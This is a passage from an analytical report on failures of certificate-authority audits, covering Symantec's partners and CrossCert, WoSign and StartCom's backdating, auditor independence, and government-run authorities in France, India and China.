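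Root programs could read all of this, but Mozilla raised no objection when it received the opinions. It later decided that, having accepted the qualifications then, it could not fairly act against Symantec on them alone. Mozilla understood that at least one other root program had pressed Symantec harder over GeoRoot. Mozilla's list records no program that reduced its trust in Symantec because of an audit opinion.

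### GeoRoot and the partners without audits

The three GeoRoot customers with missing or unacceptable audits posed different levels of risk. Intel's intermediate was kept in storage and used once a quarter to sign a list of revoked certificates, and Mozilla had privately agreed that it needed no audit. Aetna, an insurer, and UniCredit, a bank, put off their audits over what Symantec called "many discussions, requests, and delays".

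UniCredit's intermediate could issue a certificate for any website. In 2016 the bank repeatedly issued certificates that broke the Baseline Requirements, for instance by leaving out the field that lists the domain names. Its practice statement wrongly described that field as optional. When Mozilla surveyed authorities in March 2016, Symantec replied that it had disclosed all its intermediates along with their audits, which was untrue of UniCredit's intermediate. Symantec later called this an oversight.

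In July 2016 UniCredit finally produced an assessment, which did not meet the WebTrust standard. Symantec told the bank to stop issuing certificates but let it keep the intermediate until the end of November so that it could continue publishing its revocation list. UniCredit issued another certificate in October, and Symantec then revoked the intermediate. Mozilla read the Baseline Requirements as requiring revocation as soon as Symantec withdrew the bank's right to issue. KPMG had correctly identified the problem and reported it two years in a row, but Symantec chose to delay, and the root programs that had read the reports allowed it.

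Two other intermediates went unaudited because of a misunderstanding about scope. Symantec ran them for NTT DoCoMo, a Japanese telephone company, but counted them as part of GeoRoot and so left them off its own list of audited certificates. DoCoMo had no separate audit, so no auditor examined the infrastructure behind these intermediates until the 2015–2016 audits.

Mozilla also had trouble working out what the audits covered. One item on its list concerned intermediates that could issue working website certificates but had only the general WebTrust audit, not the one for the Baseline Requirements. Markham removed the item in April 2017 after Symantec published further reports. Sleevi objected that a footnote in the reports excluded several of the intermediates. He also quoted the auditor's statement that its examination "did not extend to the controls exercised by these external registration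 authorities". Markham then restored the item.

### One year, two sets of opinions

Symantec split its audit for the year to November 2016 into two periods, each with its own set of opinions. The opinions for the first period, which ended on 15 June, repeated most or all of the previous year's findings. Those for the second were mostly unqualified, and Mozilla thought their few exceptions were minor. Mozilla suspected that Symantec had split the audit to avoid a qualified opinion on the whole year.

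Symantec said it had needed until mid-2016 to finish its repairs. The dates support this, since it completed its review of staff access and the overdue background checks that June. The split hid nothing, because both sets of opinions were public, but it gave Symantec a recent and nearly clean report to show. KPMG dated its letters 28 February 2017, and Mozilla received them on 1 April, a delay that Symantec attributed to proofreading and corrections.

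The missing partner audits, which KPMG had reported in the two previous years, do not appear in either set. Symantec acknowledged that its partners' audits were still deficient in 2016 and said it had informed the root programs in covering letters. Anyone who read only the opinions would have concluded that Symantec had solved the problem.

### CrossCert

Symantec also used partners as registration authorities (RAs). They checked applicants in markets where Symantec wanted local staff and language skills, and could then have certificates issued from Symantec's own intermediates. By 2014 only four could still do this for website certificates: CrossCert in Korea, Certisign, Certsuperior and Certisur. The certificates did not show which partner had approved them.

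On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, reported about 270 suspicious certificates from several authorities, which he had found by searching the Certificate Transparency logs for words such as "test" and "example". In *Symantec Response T*, Steve Medin (2017) of Symantec wrote that 127 of them came from Symantec and that CrossCert had approved them all. Some contained domains that neither company owned and that CrossCert had not properly checked. Symantec stopped CrossCert from issuing that day, and the next day it revoked the 31 certificates that were still valid.

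After the 2015 affair, Symantec had added a software check for this kind of mistake. It blocked any request containing a risky word such as "test" until someone cleared the flag. The check produced many false alarms (the domain flatestimate.com would trigger it, for example), so Symantec let trained staff at its partners clear flags themselves. CrossCert's managers authorised their staff to clear the flags on test certificates. Symantec's logs recorded this, but nobody at Symantec was reviewing the cleared flags.

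CrossCert had clean audits throughout this time. In November 2016 the Korean office of Ernst & Young gave it two unqualified opinions for July 2015 to June 2016, one on the general criteria and one on website certificates. The second, *Report of the Independent Accountant*, accepts CrossCert's assertion that it properly authenticated certificate applicants.

Medin pointed out that CrossCert had issued all 127 certificates either before June 2012 or after June 2016, so the auditor could not have found any by sampling the audited year. However, Symantec's first report shows that CrossCert issued 93 certificates for an organisation called "test" between 21 October 2016 and 18 January 2017. Ernst & Young signed its opinions on 21 November, during that period. The opinions did not cover those months, but they were the latest evidence available about CrossCert.

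Ernst & Young could have found some faults that existed during the audited year. In its second set of answers to Mozilla, Symantec (2017) confirmed that CrossCert's practice statement dated from June 2012, although the Baseline Requirements call for a yearly update. Ernst & Young cited that version of the statement by number in both opinions. Symantec also sampled CrossCert's validation records and found them seriously deficient, partly because CrossCert had not fully logged the telephone calls it used to verify applicants.

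Ernst & Young had tested 25 certificates from the audited year. By April 2017 Symantec had reviewed 8,459 of CrossCert's active certificates and found errors in 200, or about 2.4%. If the rate was similar in the audited year, a random sample of 25 had a slightly less than even chance of including a certificate with errors.

The audit also covered only three of the five Symantec intermediates from which CrossCert could issue. According to Symantec, Ernst & Young first said that CrossCert had not disclosed the full list, and later that CrossCert had disclosed it but cut the number to be sampled to save money. The opinion did not mention this limit, and Symantec did not notice it until the investigation.

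The cut in scope does little to explain why the audit missed the test certificates. A participant in Mozilla's discussion traced 114 of them to their intermediates, and 99 came from one that the audit covered. But the cut shows that the company under audit could narrow the audit to suit its budget without any warning to the people who relied on the result.

### Why a partner's bad audit left Symantec's opinion clean

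Certsuperior, the Mexican partner, received a much harsher audit than CrossCert. Its earlier auditor, Smart IT, had no WebTrust licence but issued an *Auditor's Report* without exceptions in November 2015. Symantec's compliance staff noticed the missing licence in 2016 and made Certsuperior hire a licensed auditor, Deloitte.

Deloitte qualified its opinion on Certsuperior. It found that people without a trusted role could access validation requests, and that Certsuperior had not separated its validation computers from the rest of its network. Certsuperior's security scans covered only its public website, and the people who ran them lacked technical skill and independence. Deloitte also called the published practice statement illegible.

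Symantec gave Certsuperior 90 days to fix these problems, and a point-in-time audit then confirmed that Certsuperior had fixed them. But Symantec did not check the certificates Certsuperior had issued in the meantime, and it did not tell Mozilla about the qualified opinion. Symantec later told Mozilla that the findings would have appeared in Symantec's own audit if Certsuperior had not fixed them.

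KPMG's opinion concerned Symantec's controls, one of which was to collect the partners' audit reports and follow up any problems. Symantec explained that KPMG looked at whether the reports had arrived, whether their periods were continuous, what opinions they gave, and what Symantec planned to do about any faults. A damning report could therefore count as evidence that the control was working, as long as there was a plan to fix the faults. This is why KPMG qualified its opinion over the GeoRoot partners, whose reports were missing, but not over Certsuperior, whose report was damning but had been followed by such a plan.

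KPMG's check of the paperwork was incomplete. Certisur had never had a Baseline Requirements audit, and CrossCert had none covering any period before 2015–2016. Symantec conceded that it and KPMG "failed to note that we were missing some of the required audits". Certisign's auditor, the Brazilian office of Ernst & Young, sent a letter that gave the audit period as one year in the introduction and two years in the conclusion. Symantec asked several times for a correction.

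No audit covered the four partners' power to trigger the issue of Extended Validation certificates, for which an authority also verifies the owner's legal identity. These certificates require a special audit, which none of the partners had. According to Mozilla's list, three partners used this power in 2014 and 2015, but Symantec, in its May 2017 answers, counted four cases at two partners. Symantec discovered these cases itself, rechecked the information and was satisfied with it, but did not report them to Mozilla at the time.

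Deloitte's findings were a useful warning. When Symantec later reviewed its partners' certificates, Certsuperior had the highest error rate of the four, about 5% (228 errors in 4,316 certificates). The rates for Certisign and Certisur were below 1%. Many of the errors may have been trivial, since Symantec's examples include misspelled company names and addresses that used the old name of Mexico City. Still, if Symantec had checked a few hundred of Certsuperior's certificates after reading Deloitte's report, it would very probably have found some of the errors.

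### Symantec blames the audits

Symantec said it had relied on its partners' WebTrust audits and that the auditors had let it down. It had trained the partners' staff and tested them every year, and its software checked technical details such as key lengths. But it depended on the audits for evidence that the partners were verifying applicants properly. Symantec stopped accepting reports from Ernst & Young's Korean and Brazilian offices and announced in February 2017 that it would end the RA program for website certificates.

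The rules partly supported this position. An authority must normally check a 3% sample of its certificates every quarter, but Symantec said it could rely on a partner's yearly WebTrust audit instead. Symantec also had good reason to complain about an audit whose scope the client had cut without the auditor's opinion mentioning it.

Mozilla replied that Symantec had not read the audits carefully enough to rely on them. Some were of the wrong type, one omitted intermediates that the partner was using, and Certsuperior's contained clear warnings. Mozilla concluded that Symantec's claim to have overseen its partners "rings fairly hollow" and called it luck that the other three had not behaved as CrossCert did. The Baseline Requirements also make an authority as responsible for delegated work as for its own.

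Mozilla's argument is stronger, mainly because Symantec's own software had flagged CrossCert's test certificates as suspicious, and its own logs showed that CrossCert had overridden the flags. Symantec could therefore have found the certificates without an auditor. A monthly report of overridden flags, which Symantec introduced afterwards, would probably have exposed the practice within weeks. KPMG had already criticised Symantec for not reviewing system logs in 2015, and Symantec had reported that problem as fixed.

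### 127 certificates or 30,000

On 23 March 2017 the Chrome team announced that it no longer had confidence in Symantec's issuing practices. It wrote that the initial 127 mis-issued certificates had grown to "at least 30,000". TechTarget reported that Symantec called this exaggerated and misleading and insisted that the number was 127.

Symantec and Google were counting different things. Symantec counted the certificates from Ayer's search that it had confirmed as wrongly issued. Google's figure matches the number of active certificates that the four partners had approved. Symantec put that number at roughly 11,600 from CrossCert and 20,000 from the other three, and had promised to re-examine all of them.

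By late April Symantec had reviewed about 23,000 of these certificates and found errors in 474, or about 2%. The number of faulty certificates was therefore higher than 127 but far lower than Google's figure of 30,000. Google's figure makes more sense as a count of certificates that nobody could vouch for. That description fits CrossCert's certificates well, because Symantec had judged CrossCert's records too poor to rely on and was validating every certificate again. It is less fair to the other three partners, because Symantec had found no systematic failure in their work. But Symantec was relying largely on the partners' own records, and Mozilla doubted those too, given the state of some of the audits.

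### The staged distrust

The Chrome team first planned to shorten the accepted lifetime of Symantec's certificates from 33 months to nine over six releases of Chrome, rather than reject them all at once. It also planned to stop displaying their Extended Validation status for at least a year. Firefox's usage data showed that Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of the browser's certificate checks, although the team thought this overstated the disruption that rejecting them all would cause.

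In April Symantec made a counter-proposal that consisted largely of more audits. An outside auditor would examine all its active Extended Validation certificates and its review of the partners' work, and Symantec would have a WebTrust audit every quarter until four in a row were clean. Symantec warned that many large companies had built its certificates into devices and mobile apps that they could not quickly change. Alex Gaynor, a Mozilla employee writing in a personal capacity, replied that this problem would result from total distrust, which Google had not yet proposed. Another participant asked why users should accept "more audits" from a company with this record, a reasonable question given that Symantec had not lacked audit reports.

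Over the following months the browser makers moved towards full distrust of Symantec. Under the plan they settled on at the end of July 2017, independent operators would issue certificates on Symantec's behalf while it rebuilt its systems. Symantec chose DigiCert, another authority, to do this, then decided to sell DigiCert its whole certificate business instead of rebuilding. Markham had told Mozilla's mailing list that Firefox would adopt Google's final date unless Mozilla decided on an earlier one.

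Google's *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) gave website owners more than a year to adapt. DigiCert was to take over issuance by 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, due in April 2018, would reject Symantec certificates issued before 1 June 2016, the date from which Google had required Symantec to log every certificate it issued. Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes these older certificates as the ones most at risk. Chrome 70 would reject the rest in October 2018, except those issued by a few intermediates that other organisations ran under separate audits. Firefox planned the same two steps for May and October 2018.

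## WoSign and StartCom, 2016: who checks the auditor

Mozilla permanently refused all audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong in October 2016, the year before Symantec stopped accepting reports from two other Ernst & Young offices. The Hong Kong office was the auditor of WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority. WoSign (2016) counted 101,485 website certificates that it had issued in 2015, some through a free service that began that January.

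Markham publicly raised three incidents in August 2016, and Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues* grew to thirteen entries. Mozilla decided that one was not WoSign's fault and that a few were minor. The serious ones involved certificates for domains the applicant did not control, certificates with false dates, and WoSign's hidden purchase of StartCom, another certificate authority.

### Certificates for other people's domains

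To get a free certificate, an applicant placed a file containing a code on the website, and WoSign's system fetched it. From January to April 2015, the applicant could also choose the port, the numbered channel through which the system connected. Websites normally use ports 80 and 443, but an ordinary user of a shared server can usually open a port above 1024. Someone with an account on a university's machine could therefore pass the test for the university's domain. A researcher obtained a certificate for a university's domain this way and told Google, which told WoSign. WoSign fixed the flaw in just over an hour. It listed 72 certificates that it had validated through unusual ports, then admitted that its system had not directly recorded the port.

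An applicant named Stephen Schrauger found a worse flaw in June 2015. While requesting a certificate for med.ucf.edu, he asked by mistake for www.ucf.edu as well, and WoSign approved it. He then used his personal page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to get certificates for github.com itself. One bug let anyone who controlled a subdomain get a certificate for its parent domain. Another let an applicant add any domain to a request after passing the check for domain control.

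WoSign's staff noticed the GitHub certificates the next day because "github" was on a list of high-value names. They revoked the certificates but did not look for the cause. The bugs remained until an unrelated update fixed them in August, and WoSign eventually counted 33 affected certificates. Almost a year later, Schrauger told Google that the ucf.edu certificate was still valid.

### How Mozilla proved the backdating

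From 1 January 2016, the Baseline Requirements banned new certificates signed with SHA-1, an ageing hash function. Browsers enforced the ban by checking each certificate's start date. The certificate authority fills in that date, so it could get round the ban by backdating the certificate to 2015.

Mozilla's *WoSign and StartCom* examines a type of SHA-1 certificate that WoSign's staff seemed to issue by hand. The start times fell almost entirely within Chinese office hours, with a gap at lunchtime. But 62 certificates had start times spread over all 24 hours of Sunday 20 December 2015. The staff were unlikely to have worked through that Sunday and approved a record number of requests.

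Six of the 62 also contained timestamps from Certificate Transparency logs. An authority has to obtain such a timestamp before it signs the finished certificate, so the certificate cannot be older than the timestamp. The six timestamps were 10 to 28 days later than the certificates' start dates. Among the rest of WoSign's 898 certificates with embedded timestamps, the gap never exceeded 51 hours. Three of the six timestamps were from January 2016, which proved WoSign had signed those certificates after the ban.

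Another clue came in July 2016 from a researcher testing StartCom's automatic issuing service. The researcher changed one parameter in the request and obtained two SHA-1 certificates from WoSign, both dated 20 December 2015.

WoSign at first blamed software bugs for these eight certificates and insisted that the others were genuine. It later admitted to backdating 64 certificates, according to Coclin in *Trust on the Public Web*. SecurityWeek reported that WoSign's chief executive, Richard Wang, had approved the backdating and lost his post.

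### The purchase of StartCom

StartCom was an Israeli certificate authority with its own root certificates in the browsers. A lawyer who read the Israeli company documents for Mozilla confirmed that WoSign had owned all of StartCom since 1 November 2015. Mozilla's rules required WoSign to disclose the change of ownership. Instead, WoSign denied the acquisition and later described it as "an equity investment" in a company that ran independently.

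StartCom's certificates suggested a link with WoSign's operations. In December 2015, their serial numbers began to follow an unusual WoSign pattern in which the first hexadecimal digit was always between 1 and 6. The days when StartCom issued few certificates also shifted from Friday and Saturday, the Israeli weekend, to Saturday and Sunday.

The same false date then appeared at StartCom. Tyro, an Australian payments company, had a SHA-1 certificate, issued by a Symantec brand, that expired on 7 June 2016. The next day, a StartCom SHA-1 certificate for Tyro appeared in the public logs, dated 20 December 2015, when StartCom's website was closed for an upgrade. The certificate had no embedded timestamp to confirm when it was issued, but Mozilla thought it far more plausible that StartCom had backdated it than that Tyro had bought it six months early from a new supplier. Mozilla decided to treat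 WoSign and StartCom as a single authority.

### What Ernst & Young Hong Kong reported

The auditors' 2015 report on the Baseline Requirements listed two problems. WoSign had issued 1,132 SHA-1 certificates that were valid beyond 1 January 2017, which the rules advised against but did not forbid. It had also issued 392 certificates with duplicate serial numbers, which a customer had reported. The auditors wrote that they understood WoSign had acted to prevent a recurrence. But WoSign reused serial numbers on two pairs of intermediates with start dates in May and July 2015, and again on two test certificates in November.

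WoSign had told the auditors about both problems. The report did not mention the port flaw, which WoSign had kept from the auditors, or the flaw that Schrauger found. WoSign first argued that these flaws were too technical for most auditors to discover, but later accepted that it should have disclosed the port flaw.

Mozilla partly agreed with the auditors, writing that a certificate authority is responsible for disclosing issues to its auditor and that the auditor is not responsible for discovering them. Mozilla based its case against the Hong Kong office on two other matters that did not depend on what WoSign disclosed.

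One was a group of faults that Google had noticed in April 2015. All or most of WoSign's certificates had wrong or missing policy identifiers, and 15,211 contained an advertisement in a field reserved for verified facts about the customer. Google thought a competent auditor should have caught many of these faults, and the sampling odds support that view. The certificates with advertisements made up about 15% of WoSign's output for 2015, so a random sample of 25, the number CrossCert's auditor tested, would have had a 98% chance of including one. The same sample would have had less than a 1% chance of including any of the 33 certificates affected by Schrauger's flaw, so an auditor would have had to find that flaw by testing the application process.

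The other matter was old software on WoSign's validation server. A reader, Paul Pearce, noticed that a screenshot from the server in WoSign's first incident report showed a program that appeared to date from December 2011. The audit covered the network security rules, which require an authority to install recommended security patches within six months. None of the missing patches fixed an especially severe flaw, but Mozilla expected an auditor to notice if an authority had no working routine for patching.

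Neither point shows that the auditors were dishonest. Mozilla concluded only that they had "failed to detect multiple issues they should have detected".

### The ban and StartCom's failed return

Wilson (2016) announced in *Remediation Plan for WoSign and StartCom* that Firefox would reject certificates with start dates after 21 October 2016 from seven WoSign and StartCom roots. WoSign had falsified start dates before, so she warned that any further backdating would end trust in the roots immediately. Google (2016) found that WoSign had knowingly and intentionally broken the rules, and Apple and Microsoft also acted against both authorities.

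Mozilla usually responds to a poor audit by requiring a new one rather than banning the auditor. Its *CA/Auditor Mistakes* requires the authority to use either another firm or the same one with a plan for correcting its work. Markham said the ban on Ernst & Young Hong Kong was permanent and applied to its work anywhere in the world, but did not cover the firm's other offices. In October 2026, the Hong Kong office was still the only auditor listed under "Disqualified Auditors" in Mozilla's *CA/Auditor Compliance*.

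StartCom tried to return in 2017 under Qihoo 360, the Chinese security company that had been WoSign's largest shareholder. It had new roots, and a Qihoo team had rewritten its customer systems. Mozilla had demanded a security audit as well as the usual WebTrust audits, and the security firm Cure53 found many security flaws in the new code. A second test a couple of months later showed that StartCom had fixed most of them, but it also found quite a few more.

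StartCom's WebTrust opinions were heavily qualified. The auditors found that StartCom had written a risk analysis process and a business continuity plan but had put neither into practice. StartCom could not guarantee the integrity of its audit logs, and its monitoring could not detect security-related changes to its certificate systems.

Meanwhile another authority, Certinomis, had signed StartCom's new hierarchy with its own trusted key. Firefox therefore accepted about 50,000 StartCom certificates before Mozilla had approved the company's return. Markham (2017) proposed on 14 September that StartCom start again with another set of roots and obtain clean audits first. Two months later, StartCom's chairman announced its closure in *Termination of the certificates business of Startcom* (Tan, 2017).

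This time the audits worked much as intended. The auditors reported serious faults in a public audit opinion, and Mozilla acted on it. It probably helped that StartCom was asking for admission, since refusing it was less disruptive than removing an established authority, and that Mozilla was already scrutinizing the company.

### Licences and accreditation

Ernst & Young Hong Kong belonged to a large, well-known firm. Wilson's conditions for WoSign's return called for a licensed WebTrust practitioner "other than EY Hong Kong", which implies that the office was licensed too. A CPA Canada licence shows that a firm may perform these audits, but much still depends on the people who do them. Mozilla makes this point about both schemes and stresses the role of the local office. Results vary widely even within one firm. In August 2018, Thayer praised a qualified report from Ernst & Young's Danish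 office and criticised clean ones from New York in the same message, *Misissuance and BR Audit Statements*. Since 2020 Mozilla has also checked the qualifications of individual auditors.

Anyone can check a European assessor's accreditation. Sleevi showed how with TÜViT, the assessor that had missed the coding error at T-Systems. The audit letter gives the assessor's accreditation number, and the German accreditation body, DAkkS, publishes the matching certificate. Anyone who thinks an assessor has done poor work can complain to the assessor or to DAkkS.

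Sleevi found the complaints procedure weak in practice. Under ISO/IEC 17065, only people who took no part in an audit may resolve complaints about it, yet Matthias Wiedenhorst, who answered Sleevi, was named as the lead auditor. Sleevi also pointed out that nobody has to warn the public when an accreditation body suspends an assessor, and that the assessor's earlier certifications may remain in force.

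According to TÜViT, Germany's supervisor of trust services, the Federal Office for Information Security, agreed that the error was minor and thought three months would be soon enough to revoke the faulty certificates. A public supervisor's agreement with an assessor therefore may not satisfy the browser makers.

### Incidents that everyone knew about except the auditor

Thayer's complaint about the New York office concerned Comodo, then one of the larger authorities. Mozilla's public bug tracker, Bugzilla, listed several incidents from Comodo's latest audit period, including a faulty method of checking who controlled a domain, but Ernst & Young's reports were clean. In October 2018, Comodo admitted that it had not given its auditor the evidence of these incidents, and said it had not meant to mislead anyone. A different auditor, Scott S. Perry CPA, also omitted a known incident from its reports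 on some of DigiCert's intermediates.

Thayer wanted authorities to disclose incidents but added, "I also expect auditors to discover them." This went further than Mozilla's position on WoSign two years earlier, but it was reasonable because the incidents were by then on a public website. An auditor could have found Comodo's incidents in a few minutes by searching for the company's name.

Some omissions may have been deliberate. In *Misissuance of certificates* (2016), a participant in a CA/Browser Forum discussion described preliminary audits in which the authority or the auditor found faulty certificates, the authority revoked them and corrected its documents, and the auditor then gave a clean opinion. The participant had heard this from others and named no firm, so the account is weak evidence of how common the practice was.

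Thayer considered ETSI audits an even bigger problem, since an assessor could not issue a qualified report. ETSI's electronic signatures committee and ACAB'c, the council of accredited European assessors, replied jointly that assessors do examine how an authority handles incidents, including those on Bugzilla, and check that any resulting changes work. They thought it unwise to publish weak points, but offered to discuss adding information about incidents to the public attestation letter.

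Thayer accepted that an authority should repair a serious vulnerability first. He argued that publishing it afterward would inform the people who rely on the authority and help other authorities avoid the same mistake. He also asked whether the public letter would mention an authority that repeatedly failed to answer incident reports within 24 hours, a fault that had recently led to several qualified WebTrust opinions.

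The argument for secrecy applies only until a problem is fixed, so Thayer had the better case, and European practice moved towards his position. A TÜViT letter for T-Systems (TÜV NORD, 2019) lists minor non-conformities and refers to incidents on Bugzilla. By 2025 the certificate authority certSIGN was publicly reporting its own audit findings (Petcu, 2025).

### Mozilla's bug reports on auditors

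Mozilla also began to record auditors' failures on Bugzilla. Anyone can open a report when an auditor has missed or left out a problem at a certificate authority. The purpose is to reveal patterns, since a single oversight may mean little.

The report on TÜViT led the firm to improve its audits. In Thayer's *TÜViT* (2018), Wiedenhorst disclosed that the auditors had sampled five certificates and run them through automatic checkers, which did not test the faulty field. They had then opened one certificate by hand and misread it. TÜViT retrained its auditors and told them to run the checkers on every publicly logged certificate from the audit period. Auditors following this rule no longer rely on a sample to find faults that the checkers can detect, but the checkers could not detect the T-Systems error.

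Thayer's *Ernst & Young New York* had no such result. It records the clean Comodo audits and contains no reply from the auditor. A later comment adds that Ernst & Young's Belgian office gave a clean report in 2020 to Sectigo, formerly Comodo's certificate business, despite many disclosed incidents. There are similar entries for the Korean office that audited CrossCert and for the Israeli office that had given StartCom clean audits before its removal.

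Auditors do not have to answer these reports, and Mozilla acknowledges that some firms tightly control what employees may say in public. Mozilla may close a report without hearing from the auditor. It also has no separate policy that sets its own requirements for auditors. A bug report can embarrass a firm or supply evidence for a ban, but it carries no penalty itself. The concentration of Ernst & Young offices in these reports suggests that the firm's audits may be worse than its competitors', but showing this would require a count of all the audits each firm performs.

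### Does it matter who pays?

An auditor who wants to be hired again next year has a reason to please the client. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) identifies repeat business as the main threat to auditors' independence when the audited company chooses and pays them.

The best-known test of this worry took place in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with 473 plants, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They left about half the plants under the existing system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also rewarded auditors for accuracy.

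Under the existing system, auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants responded by polluting less.

*Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites the experiment to support the view that audited companies should ideally neither select nor pay their auditors. That reading is sensible, but the experiment changed several things at once. The repeated measurements may have mattered as much as who paid the auditors, because an auditor who expects a second technician to repeat the measurement has good reason to report the true number.

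Certificate audits also differ from pollution audits in that a large accounting firm has many other clients and a reputation to protect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that a client commonly counts as a threat to independence when it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. A certificate authority is unlikely to provide close to that share of Ernst & Young's fees, but it could at a small specialist firm.

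None of the cases so far proves that an auditor slanted an opinion to keep a client. Lack of skill and the client's silence explain the WoSign and Comodo reports at least as well as bias does. The clearest sign that money affected an audit comes from CrossCert, which reportedly narrowed the scope of its audit to save on fees. An auditor paid from a common pool would have had less reason to agree to the narrower scope.

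Browser makers could adopt the repeated measurements without changing who pays the auditor. Outsiders can already use public logs to recheck an authority's certificates, but they can't recheck who had access to a signing system in the past. It would be a larger step for browser makers to choose the auditor. In WoSign's case, Markham recommended a limited version of this, in which Mozilla would keep the right to approve the firm that performed the extra security audit.

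## Government-operated certificate authorities

When a government runs a certificate authority, one ministry may supervise the authority, write the audit criteria and approve the auditor, and national law may prescribe a domestic audit in place of WebTrust or ETSI. An accounting firm may want to keep its client, but it at least belongs to a different organisation from the authority it audits. A government can also order its own authority to sign a false certificate. It could try to order a private company to do the same, but a company risks losing customers and can go to court, while officials normally carry out lawful instructions.

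Distrusting a state authority also does more damage, because citizens use its certificates to reach public services. The Dutch government had this problem with DigiNotar, which had signed certificates for many public bodies. In a December 2013 exchange under Mozilla's *Revoking Trust in one ANSSI Certificate* (2013), a reader asked why Mozilla had not removed a French government root. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that removal was "a big step, destructive enough that you don't want to make a mistake".

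### The rule on government audits

The CA/Browser Forum lets a government authority use the audit scheme its own law prescribes if the browser maker agrees and the criteria either match a recognised scheme's or are comparable and public. These criteria cover what the auditor checks, so a government could publish demanding ones and still have a friendly office apply them. The Forum also wants qualified auditors, but an outsider can judge an auditor's qualifications more easily than its independence from a ministry. Much therefore depends on how closely the browser maker examines the arrangement before it agrees.

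### France, 2013: an inspection device at the Treasury

ANSSI, the French government's network security agency, ran a root that signed certificates for government websites. Late on 3 December 2013, Google learned of unauthorised certificates for several of its domains and traced them to an intermediate under this root, according to Google's *Further improving digital certificate security* (2013).

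An authority at the French Treasury had created the intermediate certificate and loaded it into a device that inspects encrypted traffic between an organisation's staff and the web. When someone opens a site, the device makes a false certificate for it, decrypts the traffic, examines it and passes it on. Organisations that do this normally create a private root and install it on their own computers. The Treasury's intermediate led back to a root that browsers already trusted, so its false certificates would have worked on anyone's computer.

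ANSSI blamed "human error" during work to strengthen the finance ministry's security, in a statement that *New bad Google MITM cert* (Seltzer, 2013) quoted on a mailing list. Mozilla later wrote that the Treasury's side had decided to intercept traffic so it could block websites it considered unsafe. Both accounts can be true if the inspection was deliberate and the mistake was using a publicly trusted key for it. Google reported that people on the network knew about the inspection, and Mozilla believed the misuse had stayed inside that network.

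Neither company's account mentions an audit of the Treasury's authority, so it is unclear whether it had been audited. ANSSI said the device broke its own procedures. The faulty intermediate certificate contained no address where a browser could check whether ANSSI had revoked it, so the browser makers had to block it through their own updates. On 12 December Google announced that Chrome would accept ANSSI's certificates only for .fr and the domains of twelve French overseas territories, such as .gp for Guadeloupe. Mozilla imposed a similar limit.

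### India, 2014: a supervisor that approved the auditor

India's National Informatics Centre (NIC) issued certificates under the supervision of the Controller of Certifying Authorities (CCA). Both belonged to the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology. The fullest account of NIC's unauthorized certificates is Ben Wilson's *In the Wake of Unauthorized Certificate Issuance by the Indian CA NIC* (2014), written for the CA Security Council, a group of commercial authorities that later became the PKI Consortium.

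The first false certificates date from 25 June 2014. Google learned of some of them on 2 July, because Chrome had a built-in record of the genuine certificates for Google's sites. The CCA revoked three NIC intermediates the next day and told Google that only four certificates were false. Google already knew of others and concluded that nobody knew the extent of the breach. Microsoft identified 45 domain names at risk, 18 belonging to Google and 27 to Yahoo.

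NewsClick's *Government Digital Security Infrastructure Hacked*, an Indian press report, adds that Google went to the national computer emergency team because neither the CCA nor NIC had given it a satisfactory answer. NewsClick thought the incident would probably never have come to light without Google.

NIC had an outside auditor, a consultancy called CyberQ, which stated in 2010 that NIC met the CCA's guidelines and that these were "equivalent to WebTrust 1.0". Wilson could not confirm the equivalence from the documents. The CCA's guidelines for issuing website certificates, from April 2013, were two pages long. NIC may have had enough audits, since Indian rules also called for a check of security policy, physical security and operational planning at least twice a year. The weakness was that the CCA set the standard, approved the auditor and belonged to the same ministry as NIC.

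It is less clear whether a WebTrust audit would have prevented the false certificates, because Wilson did not know whether an insider or an intruder had made them. He said NIC did not appear to follow the network security rules that commercial authorities had adopted after DigiNotar. The Council's members wanted governments either to meet the commercial standards or to accept a technical limit that restricted them to issuing certificates for their own domains. Their argument was sound, although they had a business interest in making government authorities bear the same costs as they did.

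Microsoft blocked the three NIC intermediates. Google restricted the whole Indian government root to seven domains, including gov.in, nic.in and a bank's site. Firefox needed no such change because Mozilla had never accepted the root.

### China, 2015: CNNIC lends its authority to MCS

The China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), a non-profit body under the Cyberspace Administration of China, had two roots in Mozilla's list. In March 2015 it gave an Egyptian company, MCS Holdings, an intermediate certificate that could sign certificates for any website. It was a test certificate, valid for 23 days.

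According to Mozilla's *The MCS Incident and Its Consequences for CNNIC* (2015), MCS said that CNNIC had given it no guidance on protecting the private key. MCS put the key on what it considered its most secure machine, a firewall that could inspect encrypted traffic. When somebody on the company's network visited Google, the firewall automatically produced false certificates.

Google noticed the false certificates for its sites on 20 March. Langley (2015), a Google security engineer, wrote that Chrome and recent versions of Firefox would have rejected them, because both browsers stored a list of the keys to accept for Google's sites. The browsers had no such protection for most other sites.

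CNNIC was audited regularly, with its next audit due in April, but MCS had never been audited. Mozilla's policy required CNNIC either to technically restrict any intermediate certificate it issued to an outside company or to disclose the certificate and have it audited, starting with a readiness assessment before issuance. CNNIC did neither. Its practice statement did not provide for issuing intermediates to outsiders, and CNNIC had told Mozilla in 2012 that it never did so. CNNIC argued that a contract was enough for a test because the contract allowed MCS to sign certificates only for domains MCS owned or controlled.

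Mozilla doubted that an audit would have caught the intermediate certificate. In the usual quarterly sample of 3%, any single certificate has a 97% chance of being missed. Even if they had found it, many auditors might not have qualified their opinion over a certificate that had already expired. This argument is convincing if the auditor samples all certificates together. But an authority creates few intermediates, so an auditor who asked for a complete list of them, and received an honest one, would have found it.

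Google removed both CNNIC roots from its products but temporarily accepted existing certificates from a published list. It said CNNIC would have to put all its certificates in public logs before it could apply to be trusted again. Firefox rejected CNNIC certificates with start dates on or after 1 April 2015. Because CNNIC set those dates itself and could backdate certificates, Mozilla said in *Distrusting New CNNIC Certificates* (2015) that it would ask for a list of all valid certificates and might act if an unlisted one appeared. The discovery in 2016 that WoSign had backdated certificates showed that this precaution was reasonable.

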